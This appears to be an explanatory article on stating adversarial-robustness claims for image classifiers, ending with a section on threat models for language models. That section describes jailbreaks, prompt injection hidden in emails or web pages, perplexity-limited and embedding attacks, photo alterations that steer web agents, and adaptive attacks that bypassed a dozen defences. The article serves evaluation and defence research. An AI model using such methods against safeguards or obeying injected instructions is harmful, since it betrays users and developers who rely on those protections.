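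The attack algorithms belong in the second table, though not everyone separates them from the threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) divides a threat model into six parts. Four concern the attacker's influence on training, the attacker's knowledge, the kind of security violation and how specific the attack is. The other two, "attack computation" and "attack approach", concern how the attacker carries out the attack. These two are useful for sorting attacks but don't belong in a robustness claim because, as Carlini and colleagues write, a threat model must not constrain the attacker's approach.

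They also ask researchers to report every attack with its settings, especially the number of steps. A short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, is more useful than a long one of near-identical attacks. Researchers should also release their code and the exact trained model. Rebuilding the 2018 conference defences took Athalye, Carlini and Wagner five times as long as attacking them.

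### Details that can change the claim

A robustness claim should state the pixel scale on which its budget is measured. Many networks first rescale their inputs, for example by subtracting an average and dividing by 0.25. If an evaluator applies a limit of 8/255 after that division, each original pixel value can change by only 2/255.

Rounding the bound can also change the threat model. RobustBench marks several entries whose developers used 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is about 0.0314. A bound of 0.031 is 7.9 brightness levels, so an attacker who has to submit an ordinary 8-bit image file can move each value by at most seven levels instead of eight.

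If a defence uses randomness, its developers should state what the attacker knows about that randomness. Usually the attacker knows the distribution but not the values drawn each time the defence runs.

Some defences can refuse to classify an input. Their developers must state whether a rejection counts as a success for the attacker and how many unaltered images the defence rejects, because a defence that rejected every image would never give a wrong label. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the trade-off between rejecting adversarial images and accepting unaltered ones at different rejection thresholds. They add that in some applications a defence may reject adversarial images but must still classify images that are merely noisy.

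### Two incomplete claims, rewritten

Consider the claim that a model is "robust to FGSM and PGD". It names two algorithms but gives no data, goal, norm, budget or access, and it doesn't define "robust" with a number. It would fit a model that survived seven steps of PGD at 1/255 as well as one that survived 1,000 steps at 8/255. A complete version, with invented details, might be:

> The attacker wants any wrong label for a CIFAR-10 test image, knows the model's parameters and the defence, and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. We ran FGSM, and PGD with 100 steps of 2/255 from each of ten random starts. The model classified 88% of the 10,000 unaltered images correctly, and 51% of the images were still classified correctly under both attacks.

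This claim is still weak, because both attacks use the same gradient and neither is adapted to the defence. But readers can now see that weakness, and critics know what would count as a counterexample.

The second claim, "62% white-box robust", has a number and a level of access but no data, goal, norm or budget. Those omissions decide whether 62% is impressive. By the scores that RobustBench and Croce and colleagues listed in spring 2026, it would be:

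- a record on ImageNet at a max-norm budget of 4/255, where the best score was 59.68%
- 25th place on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 8/255
- below every defended model on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, where the lowest score was 66.09%

The percentage itself is also ambiguous. It might be the share of all test images that survive, or the share of those that the model classified correctly before the attack. If clean accuracy is 80%, the second reading gives a robust accuracy of only 0.80 × 62%, or 49.6%. Nor does the claim show whether anyone proved the 62% or only measured it. A complete version might be:

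> The attacker wants any wrong label for a CIFAR-10 test image, has the parameters and the defence code, and may change the image by up to 8/255 in max norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The model classified 90% of all 10,000 test images correctly without an attack, and 62% remained correctly classified under both AutoAttack with its standard settings and an attack we designed for this defence. We have not proved a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

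### Counting image by image

Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks on ten images that the model classifies correctly before any attack. Attack A fools the model on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 3 to 6.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
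| Survives both | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 40% |

An evaluator who reports the result of the "strongest attack" would give 60%. But the threat model lets the attacker choose a different change for each image, and the tests have already found successful changes for six of the ten. The measured robust accuracy is therefore 40%. The two calculations differ only in where the minimum over the attacks a goes:

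accuracy under the strongest single attack = min over a of (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

accuracy counted per image = (1/N) Σᵢ min over a of 1[C(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

Accuracy counted per image, where the model must withstand every attack on an image, can never be higher than its lowest accuracy under any single attack. If two attacks each fool the model on four of ten images, per-image accuracy can range from 20%, if they fool it on entirely different images, to 60%, if they fool it on the same four. Carlini and colleagues note that the two figures are often very close in practice, but still recommend per-image counting.

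Per-image counting also saves computing time, because later attacks can skip images that are already broken. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this with a small test on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 correctly. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss broke 19 of those, which left 27, and the version with the other loss broke one more. The result was 26 of 50, or 52%. (On the full test set the same network scores 59.53%, which shows how unreliable a sample of 50 is.)

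The method also makes defences easier to compare. Papers sometimes report that one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y, which is hard to interpret, especially if one of the attacks is weak. Running both attacks on both defences and counting per image gives each defence a single score, and the scores can be compared if the threat model is the same.

### What counts as breaking a claim

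A critic must stay within the stated threat model. Each altered image must be within the budget and contain only valid pixel values, and the resulting error must be of the stated kind. The critic must also keep to the stated access and query limit, but may use any attack algorithm.

To test the earlier example of a claim about Euclidean changes of up to 1.5, a critic could also search within a max-norm limit. On a CIFAR-10 image, a max-norm change of 6/255 has a Euclidean size of at most 1.30, so any successful attack within that limit refutes the claim. A max-norm change of 0.1 can have a Euclidean size of up to 5.5, so the critic would need to check that the change to each image is no larger than 1.5.

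A defence's failures outside its threat model are still informative. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained to resist max-norm changes classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Anyone choosing a classifier for outdoor cameras would want to know this, even though it doesn't contradict the max-norm claims for those networks. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in that test set.

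If the developers instead claim that a defence makes models more robust in general, fog, rotations and random noise are fair tests. Carlini and colleagues recommend them for general-purpose defences, as long as the developers don't train on them directly.

### Proved and measured bounds

One network on RobustBench has both a proved lower bound and a measured upper bound on its robust accuracy. Its developers proved that it classifies 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under every max-norm change of up to 8/255, and it classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so only 40 of the 10,000 images are in doubt.

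This precision comes with much lower accuracy. The certified network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, whereas the leading network classifies 73.71% correctly even under attack. However, the 73.71% is only an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. Researchers can avoid confusion by writing "we proved at least 32.24%" for a certificate and "73.71% survived our attacks" for a measurement.

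Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs of robustness usually cover a particular set of images, such as a test set, and guarantee nothing about other images. If new images come from the same source, the share of images proved robust in the original set is a reasonable estimate for the new ones as a group. A user can also run the verification program on each new image, if there is time.

### How RobustBench fixes the threat model

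Leaderboards set most of a robustness claim's terms in advance, so researchers have less to specify. On an early version of RobustBench's front page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, each table's heading gives the data set, norm, budget and goal ("Untargeted"), followed by the attack, AutoAttack. White-box access applies to every table.

Croce and colleagues also restrict which defences may enter. An eligible defence must:

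- have gradients that are generally not zero, which excludes defences that round their inputs
- give the same output every time for the same input, which excludes randomised defences
- contain no optimisation loop, which excludes defences that search for a cleaner version of each image before classifying it

Croce and colleagues explain that defences breaking these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much. They make an exception for defences with concrete proofs. The rules limit the defences, not the attacker, so they are part of the evaluation. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that it is weak.

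The rules make AutoAttack's results more trustworthy but don't guarantee them. On its early front page, RobustBench claimed that the robustness of eligible models could be estimated accurately without adaptive attacks, but it has since changed the wording to "mostly without". RobustBench therefore ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, even where their AutoAttack score is higher.

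For example, one entry added a component based on differential equations to an existing network that had scored 66.56%. The new model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of almost five points. Evaluators then ran Auto-PGD on the original network and tested the new model on the resulting images, which reduced its accuracy to 64.20%.

A robustness claim should identify the exact trained model, since the name of a defence can cover several. For the k-winners-take-all defence, AutoAttack gave an accuracy of 18.50% and Tramèr and colleagues reported 0.16%, but according to RobustBench's notes the second figure is for a different network. The lowest known accuracy for the network on the leaderboard is 7.40%, obtained mostly with 30 restarts of the Square Attack.

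### Which model leads?

Reports differ on which model is most robust. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the leader in all four rankings that VanillaBench covers, but RobustBench places it second in three of them and third in the other. MeanSparse is a component that developers add to a network after adversarial training. It suppresses small variations in the network's internal values.

The disagreement arises because Bunzel relies only on AutoAttack, while RobustBench attributes the lower CIFAR-10 score for MeanSparse to Auto-PGD with BPDA, the technique for getting past steps that have no useful gradient.

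| Ranking | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest known | Leader, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% |

The lower scores are the better guide, because a successful attack within the budget counts whether or not AutoAttack found it. By these scores, the network by Bartoldson and colleagues leads on CIFAR-10, and a vision transformer called MIMIR leads on ImageNet. MIMIR is ahead of the runner-up by 0.12 points, or six images out of 5,000, and classifies 78.62% of clean images correctly.

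The first row is especially useful because its MeanSparse entry is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with the extra component. Under AutoAttack the component seemed to raise accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but the whole gain disappeared under BPDA. The same happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, where MeanSparse again builds on the leading model. The results no longer give any reason to think the component helps, though they don't prove that it reduces robustness, since all the figures are upper bounds.

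These rankings may also miss recent progress. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

### The cost in clean accuracy

A defended model's clean accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what an ordinary model would achieve. Bunzel gives the example of a paper that reports 84%. If the ordinary model achieves 86%, a company may accept the loss in return for protection against attacks, but if it achieves 94%, the defended model may be unusable.

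In July 2026, VanillaBench compared the clean accuracy of 186 defended models from RobustBench with that of several ordinary models. The table shows the average loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Ranking | Defended models | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 |
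| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column is the better estimate of the loss from robustness, because the best ordinary models often have a different and stronger design. It is still rough, because for 94 models Bunzel could not find a published result for the exact architecture and used a related one instead. With exact matches only, the loss falls to 13.96 points on CIFAR-100 and rises slightly on the two CIFAR-10 rankings. The comparison also doesn't control for training data, and about a quarter of the defended models in the CIFAR-10 max-norm ranking used extra data.

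The disagreement about which model is most robust hardly affects the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is 5.82 points below the best ordinary model, and the MeanSparse version is 5.90 points below.

Two ImageNet models listed by Croce and colleagues show the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness for a single architecture. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.52% of clean images correctly and none under attack. The best ResNet-50 with adversarial training classifies 64.02% of clean images correctly and 34.96% under attack. It makes about 50% more errors on clean images than the ordinary model, which readers would miss if the paper reported only the defended model.

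### Two defence papers from 2026

Wang states most of what the form requires. The defence replaces a network's final layer with one that compares each image's internal representation with a typical representation of each class. Wang gives the data, norm, budget and clean accuracy, and assumes that the attacker knows the whole architecture. Wang also warns that the design masks gradients. The evaluation therefore attacks two smoother substitute models and transfers the resulting adversarial images to the defence, then runs the Square Attack on the defence itself.

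Added to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the defence raised measured robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. Several details that affect the first comparison appear only in the supplement:

- The CIFAR tests used a quarter of the test images, or 2,500. A score near 76% then has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, although the margin for the difference is probably smaller because both models faced the same images.
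- Auto-PGD ran for 40 steps instead of the usual 100.
- Wang left out FAB as too weak to matter.

Wang estimates that these shortcuts raise scores by about 0.5 points compared with RobustBench, and argues that the comparison is fair because the test was the same for every model. But only the original networks have RobustBench scores. A defence that masks gradients may benefit more from a shorter attack than an ordinary network does, so the shortcuts could account for part of the gain.

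The counting rule may also overstate the defence's robustness. Wang defines the worst case as the lowest accuracy under any attack in the suite. As worded, this rule gives 60% in the ten-image example, where per-image counting gives 40%.

Wang also does not specify in the threat model whether the attacker controls the other images that the network processes in the same batch. The typical representations depend partly on those images, so they can affect an image's label. An attacker who submits a whole batch could change one image's label by altering the others, which an attacker who submits a single image cannot do.

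MeanSparse seemed to improve the same network by 1.57 points until evaluators used a better attack, which is a reason for caution about Wang's gain of 2.3 points. Wang's gain is more credible because it has already been tested against attacks designed for the defence, but independent researchers would need to repeat the test on all 10,000 images with full-length attacks.

The defence in *QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) combines an image classifier with a quantum circuit. The paper's introduction describes the tests as a list of eight attacks: FGSM, PGD, APGD, VMI-FGSM, C&W, DeepFool, One-Pixel and Square Attack. These attacks use different perturbation sets. One-Pixel changes a single pixel by any amount, C&W usually looks for a small Euclidean change, and PGD usually works within a max-norm limit. The eight results therefore fall under several threat models, and readers need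 the norm and budget for each.

Azimi and colleagues measure attack success as a share of the images the model classified correctly before the attack. To compare their results with a leaderboard, readers have to multiply the clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed. For example, with a clean accuracy of 90% and an attack success rate of 20%, robust accuracy is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%.

QShield's developers also count the extra computation needed to attack it as an additional layer of defence. Like any limit on computation, this could be part of a robustness claim only if the developers stated how much computing power the attacker has and left the choice of attack method open.

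## What replaces the max-norm bound for language models?

No single bound has replaced the max-norm bound for language models, which face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for an honest user. Researchers usually place no limit on what either attacker can write. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such attacks are harder to define, prevent and measure than changes of up to 8/255 to an image.

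### Why the image bound does not carry over

An image classifier's correct answer depends on the picture, and the max-norm bound is a rough way of ensuring that an altered picture still deserves its original label. A jailbreak has no such reference point. Let M(p) be the model's response to a prompt p, and let H equal 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The developer wants

H(M(p)) = 0 for every prompt p

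This condition does not refer to an original input, so there is nothing to measure a distance from. A model that explains how to build a bomb has failed whether the prompt was a polite question or a page of gibberish.

An attacker with no limits on the input makes more sense for text than for images. Such an attacker could defeat any image classifier by swapping the picture, but a language model could in principle refuse every harmful request, however worded. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that this makes jailbreaks the easier problem, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. They reply that it is hard to specify what the model must never write, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Some attacks also seem too trivial to count, such as pasting in a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it.

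In a prompt injection, the correct response does depend on an original input, the honest user's request. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines an ideal model as one that responds exactly as it would without the injected text. In its threat model, the attacker can change the untrusted material by any amount but cannot change the user's request or the markers that separate it from that material.

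### When does an attack count as a success?

For images, the evaluator compares two labels. For jailbreaks, researchers usually have another language model judge whether a response is harmful. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared several such judges with human labels for 2,000 responses. Under one set of instructions, one judge model missed 6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 10% of the other responses. Under another set, the same model missed 42% and wrongly flagged 3%. If half the responses were successful jailbreaks, the measured success rate would be 52% with the first set of instructions and 30.5% with the second.

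A model can also have a low attack success rate for reasons other than safety. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, tested 20 attacks on 11 models and found that some models produced little harmful text because they failed to carry out the disguised request. Prompt injections are often easier to score, because an evaluator can check, for example, whether the model sent an email it should not have sent.

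Even a clear result may be impossible to reproduce, because many leading models run on their developers' servers and, as Rando and colleagues point out, developers often update them without saying so. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that some commercial models were vulnerable to attacks built on public models but resisted them after an update. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developers made the models more robust or added a filter for those particular attacks.

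### Four possible limits

Researchers have proposed several limits that could do some of the max norm's work.

| Limit on the attacker | What it simplifies | Attacker it could describe |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt must resemble ordinary text | Judges normal writing by how common its word pairs are | A user whose messages pass through a text filter |
| The model's internal representation of each word may move by up to ε | Replaces a choice among words with a continuous movement | Someone who can write directly into the model's calculations |
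| Each pixel value of an attached image may change by up to ε | Uses pixel differences to judge whether a change is noticeable or harmless | A seller whose product photos an AI agent looks at |
| A fixed number of attempts | Assumes that the attacker cannot practise elsewhere | An outsider who must send a new email for each attempt |

### Prompts that resemble ordinary text

Boreiko and colleagues limit how unusual a prompt may be. They counted how often one token, a word or part of a word, follows another in a collection of about a trillion tokens. These counts give a probability P for each step from one token to the next. For any eight tokens in a row, w₁ to w₈, the perplexity is

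(1/P(w₂ after w₁) × 1/P(w₃ after w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ after w₇))^(1/7)

The threat model requires the perplexity to stay below 38,276 throughout the prompt, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. If each of the seven steps has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If one of those steps instead has a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity rises only to 1,000, so the threat model allows a single strange word pair. If all seven steps have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity is 100,000, which is above the threshold.

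This limit suits jailbreaks because it applies to the prompt itself and needs no original to compare it with. However, it depends only on how common the prompt's word pairs are in a collection of text that is officially all English. It rejected 0.3% of a set of English requests, 68.7% of the same requests in Finnish and none in Chinese. An attacker who writes normal Finnish would therefore often fall outside the threat model.

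The experiments also show why an attacker must be able to adapt to the limit. Without the limit, the strongest attack succeeded 89% of the time on average against ten older open models. The limit ruled out nearly all of that attack's original prompts, but a version adapted to the limit still succeeded 82% of the time.

### Changes to internal representations

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analyse attacks that add a change δᵢ to the embedding of each token i, subject to

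‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i

The limit on each token's embedding is a Euclidean distance of ε. Across tokens it works like a max norm, since an attack may change every token by ε, not just one. PGD can search the allowed changes directly because embeddings, unlike words, can be changed in small steps.

The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to real words, so nobody could type them into a chatbot. Someone with a copy of the model could insert them, but could also retrain the model to stop refusing, so the limit on the size of the alteration would not describe that attacker either. Schwinn and colleagues regard attacks on internal representations mainly as a development tool.

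Harmful embeddings are useful in training because they are much faster to find than harmful prompts. Fu and Wang prove, for a simplified model on a simple prediction task, that training with a larger ε lowers an upper bound on the model's error when an attacker changes its ordinary inputs. The proof helps explain why this training protects real language models against jailbreaks, but it gives no guarantee for those models.

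### Images given to language models

Multimodal models accept images as well as text, so researchers can apply the max-norm bound to the image. The original justification still holds if the model's task is to answer a question about the picture. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used the bound to test models on four sets of questions. A standard model averaged 54.6% accuracy on clean images and 0% under their strongest attack at a bound of 8/255. A model with a robustly trained image-processing component and further adversarial training averaged 49.4% on clean images and 30.2% under attack.

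The justification for a max-norm bound no longer applies when a user attaches an image to obtain forbidden text, because the user doesn't care what the image looks like. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and set practically no limit on the change. Their attacks always succeeded. They reported the size of the changes only to show how easy the attacks were, and noted that there was no inherent reason to keep the changes small.

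An outside attacker may have a reason to limit changes to an image. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) describes an attacker who alters a product photo within a max-norm limit so that an AI agent picks that product. The photo must still show the product, but a real seller could exceed the limit by photographing it from another angle. *MIRAGE* (2026) considers a merchant or advertiser who can alter only their own uploaded image, within a fixed area of a trusted web page. This restriction is easier to justify than a particular max-norm limit because the website can enforce it.

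### Attempts and computing cost

Chen and colleagues allowed the attacker 800 attempts at each task in a benchmark for AI agents. Attackers succeeded on 8.8% of the tasks against their defended model and on 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, previously the best-defended model. These success rates depend on the number of attempts. If each attempt on a task had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the attacker would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding after one attempt, 55% after 800 and 99.3% after 5,000.

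A limit on attempts makes sense if the attacker must send a new email for each one and risks discovery, but it offers less protection if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the model. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the model's parameters, but they have released those parameters, so the assumption fails for any service that uses the released model unchanged.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption partly by arguing that attacks using the parameters produce unreadable text, which a perplexity filter can easily catch. Results from Boreiko and colleagues make this doubtful. A gradient-based jailbreak attack succeeded 28% of the time on average without their perplexity limit and 24% after they adapted it to meet the limit. However, Chen and colleagues report that their training also improved robustness to two attacks that use the parameters.

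A limit on the attacker's computation is harder to justify. Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses the target model's estimate of how likely a text is. Adapted attacks succeeded 62% of the time against both, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the second. They argue that the extra computation creates a false sense of robustness. The amount of computation is still worth reporting as a finding, since it shows defenders how much the known attacks require.

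In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also set no limit on the attacker's computation. They accept a defence that relies on a calculation beyond current technology, as cryptography does, but not one that relies on a calculation a cluster of rented processors could finish in a day.

### Access levels and attack algorithms

The distinction between white-box and black-box access carries over to language models, but the names vary.

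| The attacker sees | Nasr and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, internal states and gradients | White-box | White-box |
| Scores for the possible next tokens | Black-box (with logits) | Gray-box |
| Only the generated text | Black-box (generation only) | Black-box |

Malik and colleagues use "black-box" in another sense. They tested a defence that adds random noise to each image, against an attacker who has the model's parameters and gradients but does not know exactly what the user does to the image. In one test, the attacker even knew that the defence used noise, and the attack averaged over it. Most readers would expect a black-box attacker to know far less, so a paper should list what the attacker knows.

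The attack algorithm is still separate from the threat model. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* includes PGD in its description of what the attacker can do, but the limit on changes to the photo would be the same with any other search method.

The distinction matters more for text because the searches have been less reliable. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues demonstrated this with puzzles they knew had solutions. They tried huge numbers of short texts and found some that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce a chosen unlikely word. They then tested whether two published attack algorithms could find any text with the same effect. The better one solved 11.1% of the puzzles, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens.

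Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in published evaluations. They bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Evaluators also lose a familiar check for weak attacks, which is that an attack with no limit should always succeed. Schwinn and colleagues noted in early 2025 that even unlimited attacks on language models often failed without a lot of manual work. A failed attack could therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

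### Realism against comparability

Some researchers see the move to unlimited attackers as progress. As Rando and colleagues describe this view, the field could have invented toy problems for text, such as jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length, but chose to study attackers as they are. This answers Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attackers, since a chatbot user can type anything. Schwinn and colleagues favour simpler tests but concede that these can miss serious weaknesses. For example, people found that simply rewording harmful requests defeated most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed.

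This is a good argument against treating success in a bounded test as proof of safety, but bounded tests can still reveal failures. An unrestricted user can also type ordinary-looking prompts, so a model that fails under the perplexity limit also fails against that user. The same is true of a limit on attempts, but not of a limit on changes to embeddings, because a harmful change to an embedding may match no text that a user could enter.

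Results for language models are also harder to compare. Tests of image classifiers at 8/255 share a perturbation set and often the standard attacks, whereas a jailbreak success rate depends on how hard and how cleverly the attacker searched. Hong and colleagues add that it also depends on the model, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge. They found that some rankings of attack types reversed when they left out a single attack. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences, because they tested each defence using the procedure from its original paper.

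A bound on the prompt would fix only part of this, since it would not settle what counts as harmful or stop a developer from changing the model. Schwinn and colleagues suggest a test that avoids both problems. Researchers would train a public model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input, then see whether an attack can extract the key. The attacker may write anything, a solution certainly exists, and nobody has to judge whether the output is harmful. Such a test works well for comparing search methods, but it gives little evidence of how a commercial chatbot with several layers of filters would respond to a determined user.

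Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to understand attacks scientifically. In security work, one convincing demonstration of serious harm can be valuable even without a precise definition of "harmful". For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formal problems that let researchers measure progress.
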